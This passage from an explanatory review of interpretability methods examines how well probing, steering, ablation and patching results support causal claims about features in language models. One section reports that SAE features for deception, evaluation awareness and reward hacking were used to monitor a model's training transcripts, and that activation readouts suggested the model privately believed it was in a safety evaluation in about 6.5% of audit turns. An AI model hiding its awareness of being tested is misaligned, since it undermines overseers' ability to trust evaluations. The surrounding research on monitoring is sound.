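| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.34) | 0.07 (−0.12 to 0.29) | Not run |
| Known-entity latent, Gemma | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.24) | 0.20 (0.00 to 0.39) | Not run |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.42) | 0.61 (0.46 to 0.77) | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.23) |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama | 0.89 (0.84 to 0.95) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.40) |
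| Agreement features, Pythia | 0.946 (0.92 to 0.97) | 0.951 (0.91 to 0.98) | 0.877 (0.81 to 0.93) |

Removing the Gemma direction eliminated 0.61 of the contrast, compared with 0.07 for removing the unknown-entity latent on the same 148 pairs. Something about familiarity at that token affects whether Gemma abstains, even though neither latent carries much of it. A negative result for one latent is therefore poor evidence that the model does not use the concept the latent is named after.

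The agreement features came close to the maximum on all three measures, which shows that the tests can give high scores. Random sets of features matched for number and activity changed the logit difference by at most 0.65, compared with a natural contrast of 7.32. The comparison with the entity latents is uneven because Marks and colleagues selected their features for causal effect on natural sentences, while Ferrando and colleagues selected theirs for detection. The agreement test also edited 147 features at once, while the entity test edited a single latent.

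The high scores also come partly from the experiment's design. Che and Li edited the features at the output of all six of Pythia's layers, at the token where the model predicts the verb. An edit at the last layer can change the verb logits almost directly, which is also a weakness of Jiang's last-layer erasures. Results for the earlier layers alone would be more informative. The rescue figure of 0.877 describes only a small effect, because the early edit reduced the logit difference by just 1.21 out of 7.32.

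### Max and min

The Llama direction scored high on installation and low on removal, while the Gemma direction did the opposite. If a feature's effect were added to the effects of everything else, the two fractions would be equal. The effect must therefore depend on what the rest of the model is doing. The max and min examples used earlier to explain activation patching show how this dependence could produce either pattern.

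Let a and b be two signals that are both 0 on the comparison input and both 1 on the target. The researcher can edit only a. One model outputs max(a, b), and another outputs min(a, b).

| Run | Signals (a, b) | max(a, b) | min(a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison input | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Install a | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Target input | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Remove a | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

Installation is 1 and removal is 0 for max, and these values are reversed for min, even though a and b play identical roles in each model.

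Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the same two cases as OR and AND gates. Their example of an AND gate is an imagined circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". In it, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds only when both words are present. Attention heads that can substitute for each other, as in some accounts of self-repair, would behave like an OR gate.

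Rescue can help check these explanations. Suppose the early edit sets both signals to 0, and the researcher then restores a. The output returns fully with max, giving a rescue score of 1, and not at all with min, giving a score of 0. Gemma's scores of 0.27, 0.61 and 0.09 roughly resemble the min pattern of 0, 1 and 0. Llama's scores for installation and removal resemble max, but its rescue score of 0.26 is far below the expected 1, so redundancy alone doesn't explain its results. The early edit may have disrupted something else that the model needs to abstain.

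Che and Li's scoring of behaviour may explain some of the asymmetry. They counted each response to an entity question as either an abstention or an answer, which hides how close the model was to giving the other. Suppose a model adds the two signals and abstains when a + b reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 1, installing a causes abstention and removing it changes nothing, as with max. If the threshold is 2, the results match min. Llama and Gemma could therefore combine the same signals in the same way and differ only in how readily they abstain. For the agreement features, Che and Li measured a logit difference, which has no threshold.

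None of these possible explanations is established. Testing them would require finding the second signal and editing both together. Testing components one at a time can miss half of such a pair. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes a search that restores components one at a time, leaves each one restored, and discards any whose restoration has no effect. If the output needs two components, restoring the first has no effect, so the search discards it and keeps only the second.

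### How the value is written

"Setting a feature to 10" can mean more than one edit, because an SAE reads values with its encoder but writes them with its decoder. Adding one unit of the unknown-entity latent's decoder direction raises the encoder's reading by only about 0.28, so Che and Li had to add about 35 units to raise the reading by 10. When the SAE reconstructs an ordinary activation, a value higher by 10 adds only 10 units. The edits to the latent were therefore large for the natural values they represented, which makes their weak effects more convincing.

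Che and Li compared two ways of setting the agreement features to the same values. The decoder update adds the requested change in each feature along its decoder direction. Because the 147 directions overlap, the encoder may then output slightly different values from those requested. For the encoder-constrained update, they searched for a change to the activation that makes the encoder output almost exactly the requested values.

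| Measure | Decoder update | Encoder-constrained update |
|---|---|---|
| Largest average error in the values read back, installation | 0.21 | 0.0000003 |
| Installation | 0.946 | 0.799 |
| Removal | 0.951 | 0.981 |
| Rescue | 0.877 | 0.560 |
| Pairs with the target's verb after installation | 229 of 232 | 230 of 232 |
| Average error in the logit difference after installation | 0.60 | 1.48 |

Of the two update methods, the one that matched the requested values more closely was worse at reproducing the behaviour, except when removing the feature. Later layers take the residual stream as input, not the encoder's output, so getting the exact requested value from the encoder doesn't guarantee a realistic activation. The two methods were nearly tied on how often the model chose the right verb, and they differed only in the logits.

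The known–unknown directions are simpler to edit, because a researcher can set the projection without changing the rest of the activation. When Che and Li tried writing those values through SAE decoders instead, the part of the change perpendicular to the direction was about three quarters as long as the whole change, so such an experiment would mostly have tested something other than the intended direction.

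### Where the value is written

The number of edited tokens and layers can matter even more than the method. As a control, Che and Li fitted a refusal direction from pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they told the model to answer or to refuse. They then set the projection on the prompt's final token, at one layer, to its average for refusals. This raised refusals by 29 points on 100 new prompts. Installing a feature at its natural value can therefore have a large effect when the feature and the site are right. A large effect is easier to produce at the final token than at the name in an entity question, because the answer begins immediately after the final token.

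Edits meant to reduce refusals had a much larger effect when applied more widely. At that one layer and token, zeroing the projection lowered refusals by 5 points, and setting it to its average for answered prompts lowered them by 6. Ablating the same direction at every layer and token lowered them by 45. Refusals therefore seem to depend on the direction much more than the single-site edits suggest, although the wider ablation could also have disrupted other computations that use it.

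When Ferrando and colleagues prevented the whole model from writing along the unknown-entity direction, it declined far fewer questions. Che and Li changed the latent at one token in one layer and saw almost no drop. Both findings can be true, because the information may travel through other tokens or reappear in later layers. Che and Li's audit therefore doesn't refute the earlier evidence that the model depends on the direction as a whole, but it does undermine the inference from strong steering effects that the latent's ordinary values at the name determine whether the model abstains.

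### Limits of the audit

Che and Li did not run downstream rescue on either entity latent, so their estimates of how much the model uses those latents are only lower bounds. If a model combines redundant signals, as in max(a, b), removing one latent would score 0 however much it contributed, but rescue could reveal the contribution. So the latents may still matter alongside others, despite their low removal scores. Redundancy explains the installation scores less well, because installing one of two redundant signals should have worked.

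The entity pairs are also less closely matched than the grammatical ones. "The nurse" and "The nurses" differ in little besides number. A known film and an unknown film have different titles and may also differ in age, language and how often people write about them. Copying a direction's value from one entity to another can carry over any of these differences that affect the value.

Copying an observed value doesn't make the whole activation natural either. An edited activation might combine the unknown-entity value from an obscure film with everything else the model represents about a famous one, and no real question may produce that combination. The edited activation's distance from ordinary ones matters here, as it did for the steered activations that Mishra and colleagues studied. Che and Li checked the values their edits achieved, but they acknowledge that a natural value can be part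 of an unnatural activation, and that a high score applies only to the features, sites, tokens and method they tested. They edited the residual stream, where the patching illusion is less likely than inside an MLP block but still possible.

The models are small (70 million parameters in Pythia, about 2 billion in Gemma and 8 billion in Llama). Che and Li tested the published latents only in Gemma, and Ferrando and colleagues had already found weaker steering effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino found a similar latent in the larger Qwen3.6-27B. Its AUROC was 0.814, not clearly different from the 0.887 of a linear probe. According to Che and Li, steering with that latent alone did not improve the model's calibration, and ablating several latents together made it hallucinate more. Detection therefore carried over to a model more than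 ten times the size of Gemma 2 2B, but installation, removal and rescue at natural values remain untested there.

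## What published studies claim from which tests

Che and Li's audit shows that a claim can be too strong even when the experiments behind it replicate. To address part of this problem, three recent frameworks propose general rules for which words a given test justifies.

### A ladder of causal claims

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is for associational claims, that two things vary together. The next is for interventional claims, that changing one changes the other. The highest is for counterfactual claims, that a different value would have led to a different outcome in a particular case. Evidence from one rung can't by itself support a claim on a higher one.

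If a probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations, this shows that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. If editing the activations changes how often the model refuses, this shows that the edit works under the conditions tested. It doesn't show that researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the edit will work on new kinds of prompt.

The ladder makes clear that detecting a direction does not show that the model uses it. It is less helpful for comparing interventions, because steering, ablation and patching are all on the middle rung. In the three-coordinate model, steering along h2 or h3 supports an interventional claim, but only h2 contributes to L on real inputs, and the ladder does not capture that difference.

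Joshi and colleagues also treat necessity as a counterfactual claim that ablation can't establish. They define a component as necessary for an output if, on that input, the output would have been different without it. But researchers can test this directly for each prompt by ablation, once they have chosen a replacement value. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, whereas researchers can run a language model twice on the same prompt, remove the component the second time, and compare the logits.

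Ablation can't show that a direction is necessary in the stronger sense that nothing else could produce the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues' annotation guide for their survey of papers uses this sense, and rates "necessary" as one rung above what ablation supports. Because the word also has a weaker sense, a claim is clearer if it states which edit changed the behaviour and on which inputs.

### How often the wording exceeds the evidence

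For that survey, Joshi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 extract 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. The model gave each claim one rung for its method and one for its wording. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 99 (53.5%) were worded above their method's rung, 76 by one rung and 23 by two. A typical one-rung gap came from describing a patching experiment as finding "the circuit", and a typical two-rung gap came from describing a probe as showing what a model "encodes". The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so limited space in abstracts doesn't explain the gaps.

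The percentage depends heavily on who assigns the rungs. When seven language models classified the same claims with a fixed prompt, the share of claims with gaps ranged from 34% to 66%. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the seven, fell to 41.9% with this prompt. Agreement on the rung of each claim's wording was 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which was below the 0.6 threshold the team had set in advance.

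The rules are also inconsistent. The annotation guide puts "encodes" on the top rung, but a checklist for authors in the same paper gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an associational claim. An author could follow the checklist and still count as overclaiming. Removing the 12 claims whose gap came only from a conventional verb or the word "the" lowers the rate to 47.0%. Joshi and colleagues say that their count measures how readers could interpret the wording, not whether the findings are unreliable. The count is reasonable evidence that the field hasn't agreed on its vocabulary.

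### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in another paper titled *Position*, would let authors make causal claims as long as they disclose what those claims assume. They take this norm from econometrics, where authors are expected to say why their data single out one cause rather than another. They ask for five things:

- a statement in the abstract of whether the claim is causal;
- the strategy for identifying the cause;
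- a numbered section of assumptions, with the evidence for each;
- for each core assumption, a test, a sensitivity analysis or a description of what would count against it;
- an account of how the conclusions change if an assumption fails.

Lin and Liu list three assumptions of activation patching: the chosen components include every causal pathway, the patch does not activate a dormant parallel pathway, and the metric captures the behaviour of interest. One assumption of ablation is that the edit removes everything the model represents about the concept. Researchers can test some of these assumptions. They can check for dormant pathways with Liu and Chen's method of confining later neurons to their normal ranges, and for remaining copies of the concept by refitting a probe after an ablation.

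Lin and Liu mainly object that researchers treat a good score, such as high faithfulness or a large ablation effect, as a substitute for the missing assumptions. A large patching effect, for example, could have travelled through a dormant pathway.

They support this with two audits. In the first, one coder examined ten papers deliberately chosen from different branches of the field. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some elsewhere. Five treated a validation score as causal support without separating it from the assumptions, and three more did so in part. Only three included a sensitivity analysis.

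In the second audit, two coders independently assessed 30 papers, seeing only each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year. They again found no section dedicated to assumptions, but such a section would be in the body of a paper, so this is almost no evidence that the papers lack one. They judged that 19 or 26 papers substituted a score for assumptions, depending on how the team resolved disagreements. The coders also agreed poorly on whether papers disclosed assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The finding about full papers therefore comes only from the ten in the first audit, which Lin and Liu acknowledge can't show how common the problem is.

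### One theory for the different tests

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) offers a formal way to test a proposed mechanism. Researchers write down a simple algorithm that might explain the behaviour and match each of its variables to some part of the network. They then make corresponding changes to the algorithm and the network and check whether the results agree.

The central operation is the interchange intervention, which sets a variable to the value it would have on another input. Most activation patching is an interchange intervention on a network. If the algorithm and the network match after every change in a chosen set, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network for those changes. If they match after only some of the changes, the algorithm gets a partial score.

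Suppose the proposed algorithm for the three-coordinate model stores y in a variable M and then outputs 2M. Copying M from a run with y = 1 into a run with y = 0 makes the algorithm output 2. Swapping h2 in the same way also gives L = 2, so h2 matches M. Swapping h1 or h3 leaves L at 0, so neither matches M. Unlike the ladder, this test distinguishes h2 from h3.

The same theory covers the other tests. A probe can suggest where in the network to look for M, but a successful probe doesn't guarantee that the location has a causal role. Geiger and colleagues model ablation with a variable that records only whether the concept has been erased, so ablation can test whether a model uses a concept but not how. Tracing corresponds to measuring indirect effects and swapping values along particular connections.

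They also point out that successful interchange interventions imply some ability to control the model. The reverse isn't true, because steering can move an activation that, unlike h3, never varies on real inputs.

Even a perfect match can be misleading. In the earlier example of a patch that creates its own route, with a weight of 4 on h3, the direction (1, 0, 1)/√2 would match M exactly. A formal test of this kind still needs Lin and Liu's assumption that the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway.

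### "Necessary" in *The Confidence Manifold*

*The Confidence Manifold* takes steering as evidence that a direction affects the output, erasure as evidence that the direction is necessary, and distributed alignment search (DAS) as a measure of how many dimensions carry the effect. Drawing a separate conclusion from each causal test is more careful than using all three to support one general claim, but the individual conclusions are still too strong.

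The steering experiment added a correctness probe's direction to Qwen2-7B while it answered 617 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The error rate was 56% without steering, 61% at the strongest negative push and 52% at the strongest positive push. A random direction and a direction perpendicular to the probe's each changed the error rate by less than a percentage point. These results show that the model is sensitive to the direction, but they only weakly support the paper's description of it as "sufficient", since the model still got more than half the questions wrong at the strongest positive push.

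To test necessity, the study erased the correctness direction in five models and measured how well correctness could still be detected. The AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.51, and the paper infers that the subspace is "necessary for detection". Its introduction and conclusion call the subspace "necessary" but omit "for detection".

The erasure result doesn't support the broader claim because it measures only detection. In the three-coordinate model, erasing h1 would make a probe that reads h1 fail, but it wouldn't change L. Chance-level detection mainly shows that the erasure worked. To find out whether behaviour depends on the erased information, the study would have needed to measure the model's answers after the erasure, as Elazar and colleagues did with BERT's word predictions.

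The paper's conclusion that at most five dimensions carry the causal effect is also uncertain. DAS searched for a subspace whose contents could be swapped between correct and incorrect examples to flip the predicted correctness. In five models, the best scores came from subspaces of one to five dimensions. But a 32-dimensional subspace can contain any five-dimensional one, so a lower score at 32 could mean that the larger subspace was harder to fit, or that the swap also moved unrelated content. The differences were small, such as 0.927 against 0.906 in Mistral-7B. These scores are AUROCs, so they don't directly show how often a swap changed the model's own answer.

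### What "tracing" means in *From Behavior to Mechanism*

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) compares how six models respond to pressure from users, then examines the activations of one of them, Llama 3.3 70B. The "tracing" in its subtitle refers to linking a difference in behaviour to a direction in the activations. This isn't tracing in the mechanistic sense, because the study doesn't patch components or follow the direction's effect through later layers.

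Llama asked a clarifying question instead of answering on 42 of 100 prompts that mildly conflicted with its trained values. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt predicted this behaviour with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.87 (the average of its accuracy on the two classes). As a control, Jalal-Kamali trained a similar probe on a different model with 1 billion parameters that had read the same prompts but hadn't produced the responses. The control probe reached 0.72, which means much of the signal comes from the prompts, some of which are more ambiguous than others.

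Next, Jalal-Kamali computed the difference in means between the two groups on half of the prompts and steered with it on the other half. The largest steering vector was about as long as the median activation.

| Strength of the push | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | +3 | +6 | +12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

The abstract says that injecting the direction drives the behaviour "from 0% to 86%", which is the range from the strongest negative push to the strongest positive one. Without steering the rate was 40%, so adding the direction raised it from 40% to 86%. The steady change under both negative and positive pushes is still good evidence of control, especially since Jalal-Kamali found that the text stayed fluent at both extremes. However, the pushes were scaled to the activation's length, not to the natural difference between the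 two groups, so they don't show how much the direction contributes to ordinary responses.

The study's best evidence that the model depends on the direction comes from ablation. With the direction projected out at all 80 layers, the model asked clarifying questions on 9 of 50 prompts, down from 21. When Jalal-Kamali swapped the halves used for fitting and testing, the count fell from 23 to 5. Removing a random direction instead gave counts of 19 and 23. This experiment measures behaviour, so it tests dependence in a way that the erasure in *The Confidence Manifold* does not.

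Jalal-Kamali concludes that the direction carries most of the behaviour but not all of it, which fairly describes the ablation result. The direction might represent how ambiguous the prompt seems, for example, or a decision to ask for clarification, since removing either could reduce the number of clarifying questions. The ablation also set the projection to zero at every layer. Zero may be far from the projection's natural values, and intervening at every layer could have disrupted other computations.

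### Features that change during training

A causal result may also apply only to one version of a model. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes the model's capabilities and safety tests. *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of the card's section on the model's internals, reports that the effects of individual features can change during post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds. It also reports that the SAE analyses used early versions of the model, which may not represent the final one.

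If a feature's effects change between an early version of a model and the released one, a steering or ablation result from the early version can't establish what the feature does in the released model. Researchers would need to repeat the test on the released model or limit the claim to the version they studied. Checking that a probe still detects the feature wouldn't be enough, because the feature could remain detectable while its effect on behaviour changes.

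According to *Section 4b*, another page of the same summary, Anthropic also used SAE features for monitoring, which depends mainly on detection. An automated pipeline identified features for concepts such as deception, awareness of being evaluated, and reward hacking (earning reward in ways the developers didn't intend), then periodically checked samples of the model's training transcripts.

The summary also reports that in about 6.5% of turns in an audit, explanations generated from the model's activations indicated that it thought it was in a safety evaluation but didn't say so. According to the summary, these explanations are not mechanistic and may include made-up details. On its own, the 6.5% figure therefore describes a readout of the activations, and doesn't show that awareness of the test changed what the model did.

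### Comparing studies by what they measured

Counting a study's tests is a poor way to judge how well they support its claim. Cheng and colleagues used only steering and tracing, but those tests suited their question, which was how steering works. *The Confidence Manifold* used more kinds of test, but none measured the model's answers after erasure.

| Study | Tests | Main claim | How well the tests support it |
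|---|---|---|---|
| Elazar and colleagues | Probe; erasure, then word predictions | BERT uses parts of speech | Well for the final layer, though erasure may have removed other content |
| Turner and colleagues | Steering; predictions on ordinary text | Models use feature-related information | They show sensitivity to the added vector, not ordinary use |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Detection; steering; weight edits | The model uses these directions to recognise entities | They suggest dependence somewhere in the model, but not on the natural value at the name |
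| Cheng and colleagues | Steering; tracing of steered runs | Refusal steering works mainly by changing what heads copy | Well for steered runs |
| *The Confidence Manifold* | Probe; steering; erasure, then detection; DAS | The subspace is sufficient and necessary | They show that it is readable and has a small steering effect |
| Jalal-Kamali | Probe; steering; ablation | The direction predicts and controls clarifying questions | Well, but the route and the effect of natural values are unknown |

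### From results to wording

The next table gives the strongest claim each pattern of results justifies, assuming the experiment used suitable controls. "Installation" and "removal" here mean copying naturally occurring values between matched inputs.

| Result | Justified wording | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| A probe works on new, matched inputs | "Readable here" | The model doesn't use the information |
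| A probe fails | "This probe did not find it here" | Another probe, layer or token would work |
| A large push changes behaviour more than control directions do | "Sensitive to this edit" | The direction has no effect at its natural values |
| A push has no effect | "This edit did not change the behaviour" | Another source, layer or strength would work |
| Detection falls to chance after erasure, with behaviour unmeasured | "No longer linearly readable here" | The behaviour is unchanged, or the concept remains in nonlinear form |
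| Ablation changes behaviour more than matched controls do | "Behaviour depends on something this edit changed" | The edit removed other content or created an unnatural state |
| Ablation has no effect | "This removal was not enough to change the behaviour" | Another copy remains, or later layers compensate |
| Installation works, but removal has little effect | "Sufficient at this site on these inputs" | The model usually has another signal that is also enough |
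| Removal works, but installation has little effect | "Used at this site on these inputs" | The value works only with another signal, or the edit acts through a dormant pathway |
| Installation and removal both work | "Carries most of the difference at this site on these inputs" | The value reflects something that accompanies the concept, or the edit acts through a dormant pathway |
| A circuit traced from ordinary runs preserves the effect | "This route is enough under this ablation" | Other routes would be enough too |
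| A circuit traced from steered runs preserves the effect | "The added vector works through this route" | The unsteered model uses a different route |

None of the causal results in the table shows that the feature's label is correct. As with the known and unknown films, a copied value may reflect some other difference between the inputs. Installation, removal and tracing show what the value does, but supporting the label requires closely matched inputs and tests on new kinds of examples.

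### When one test is enough

Joshi and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view, which they attribute to Nanda and others, that interpretability should be judged by its success on tasks chosen to reflect a practical goal. On this view, a direction used for monitoring needs to catch the right cases with few false alarms, and one used for steering needs to produce the desired behaviour without serious side effects. Researchers can measure both without knowing how the model normally produces the behaviour.

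The probes that Google DeepMind built for Gemini fit this approach. Joshi and colleagues use Kramár and colleagues' paper on these probes as an example of wording that matches the evidence, because it reports how the probes perform without claiming that they reveal a mechanism.

They object to the pragmatic view because success on one set of inputs may not carry over to another. They cite SAE-based probes that failed when the data changed, and argue that stating the conditions for identifying a feature would make such failures easier to predict. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that it is an open question whether the assumptions behind the mathematical guarantees hold in deployed models. Testing the monitor on the new kind of data is often an easier first step.

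A mechanistic account is more valuable where direct testing is difficult. A developer may want to know whether a model will behave well in situations that no test has covered, or whether training has removed a dangerous tendency or only hidden it from a probe. A working monitor doesn't settle either question. But if the developer only wants the model to ask more clarifying questions, they can steer it, count the questions and check whether its other answers have become worse.
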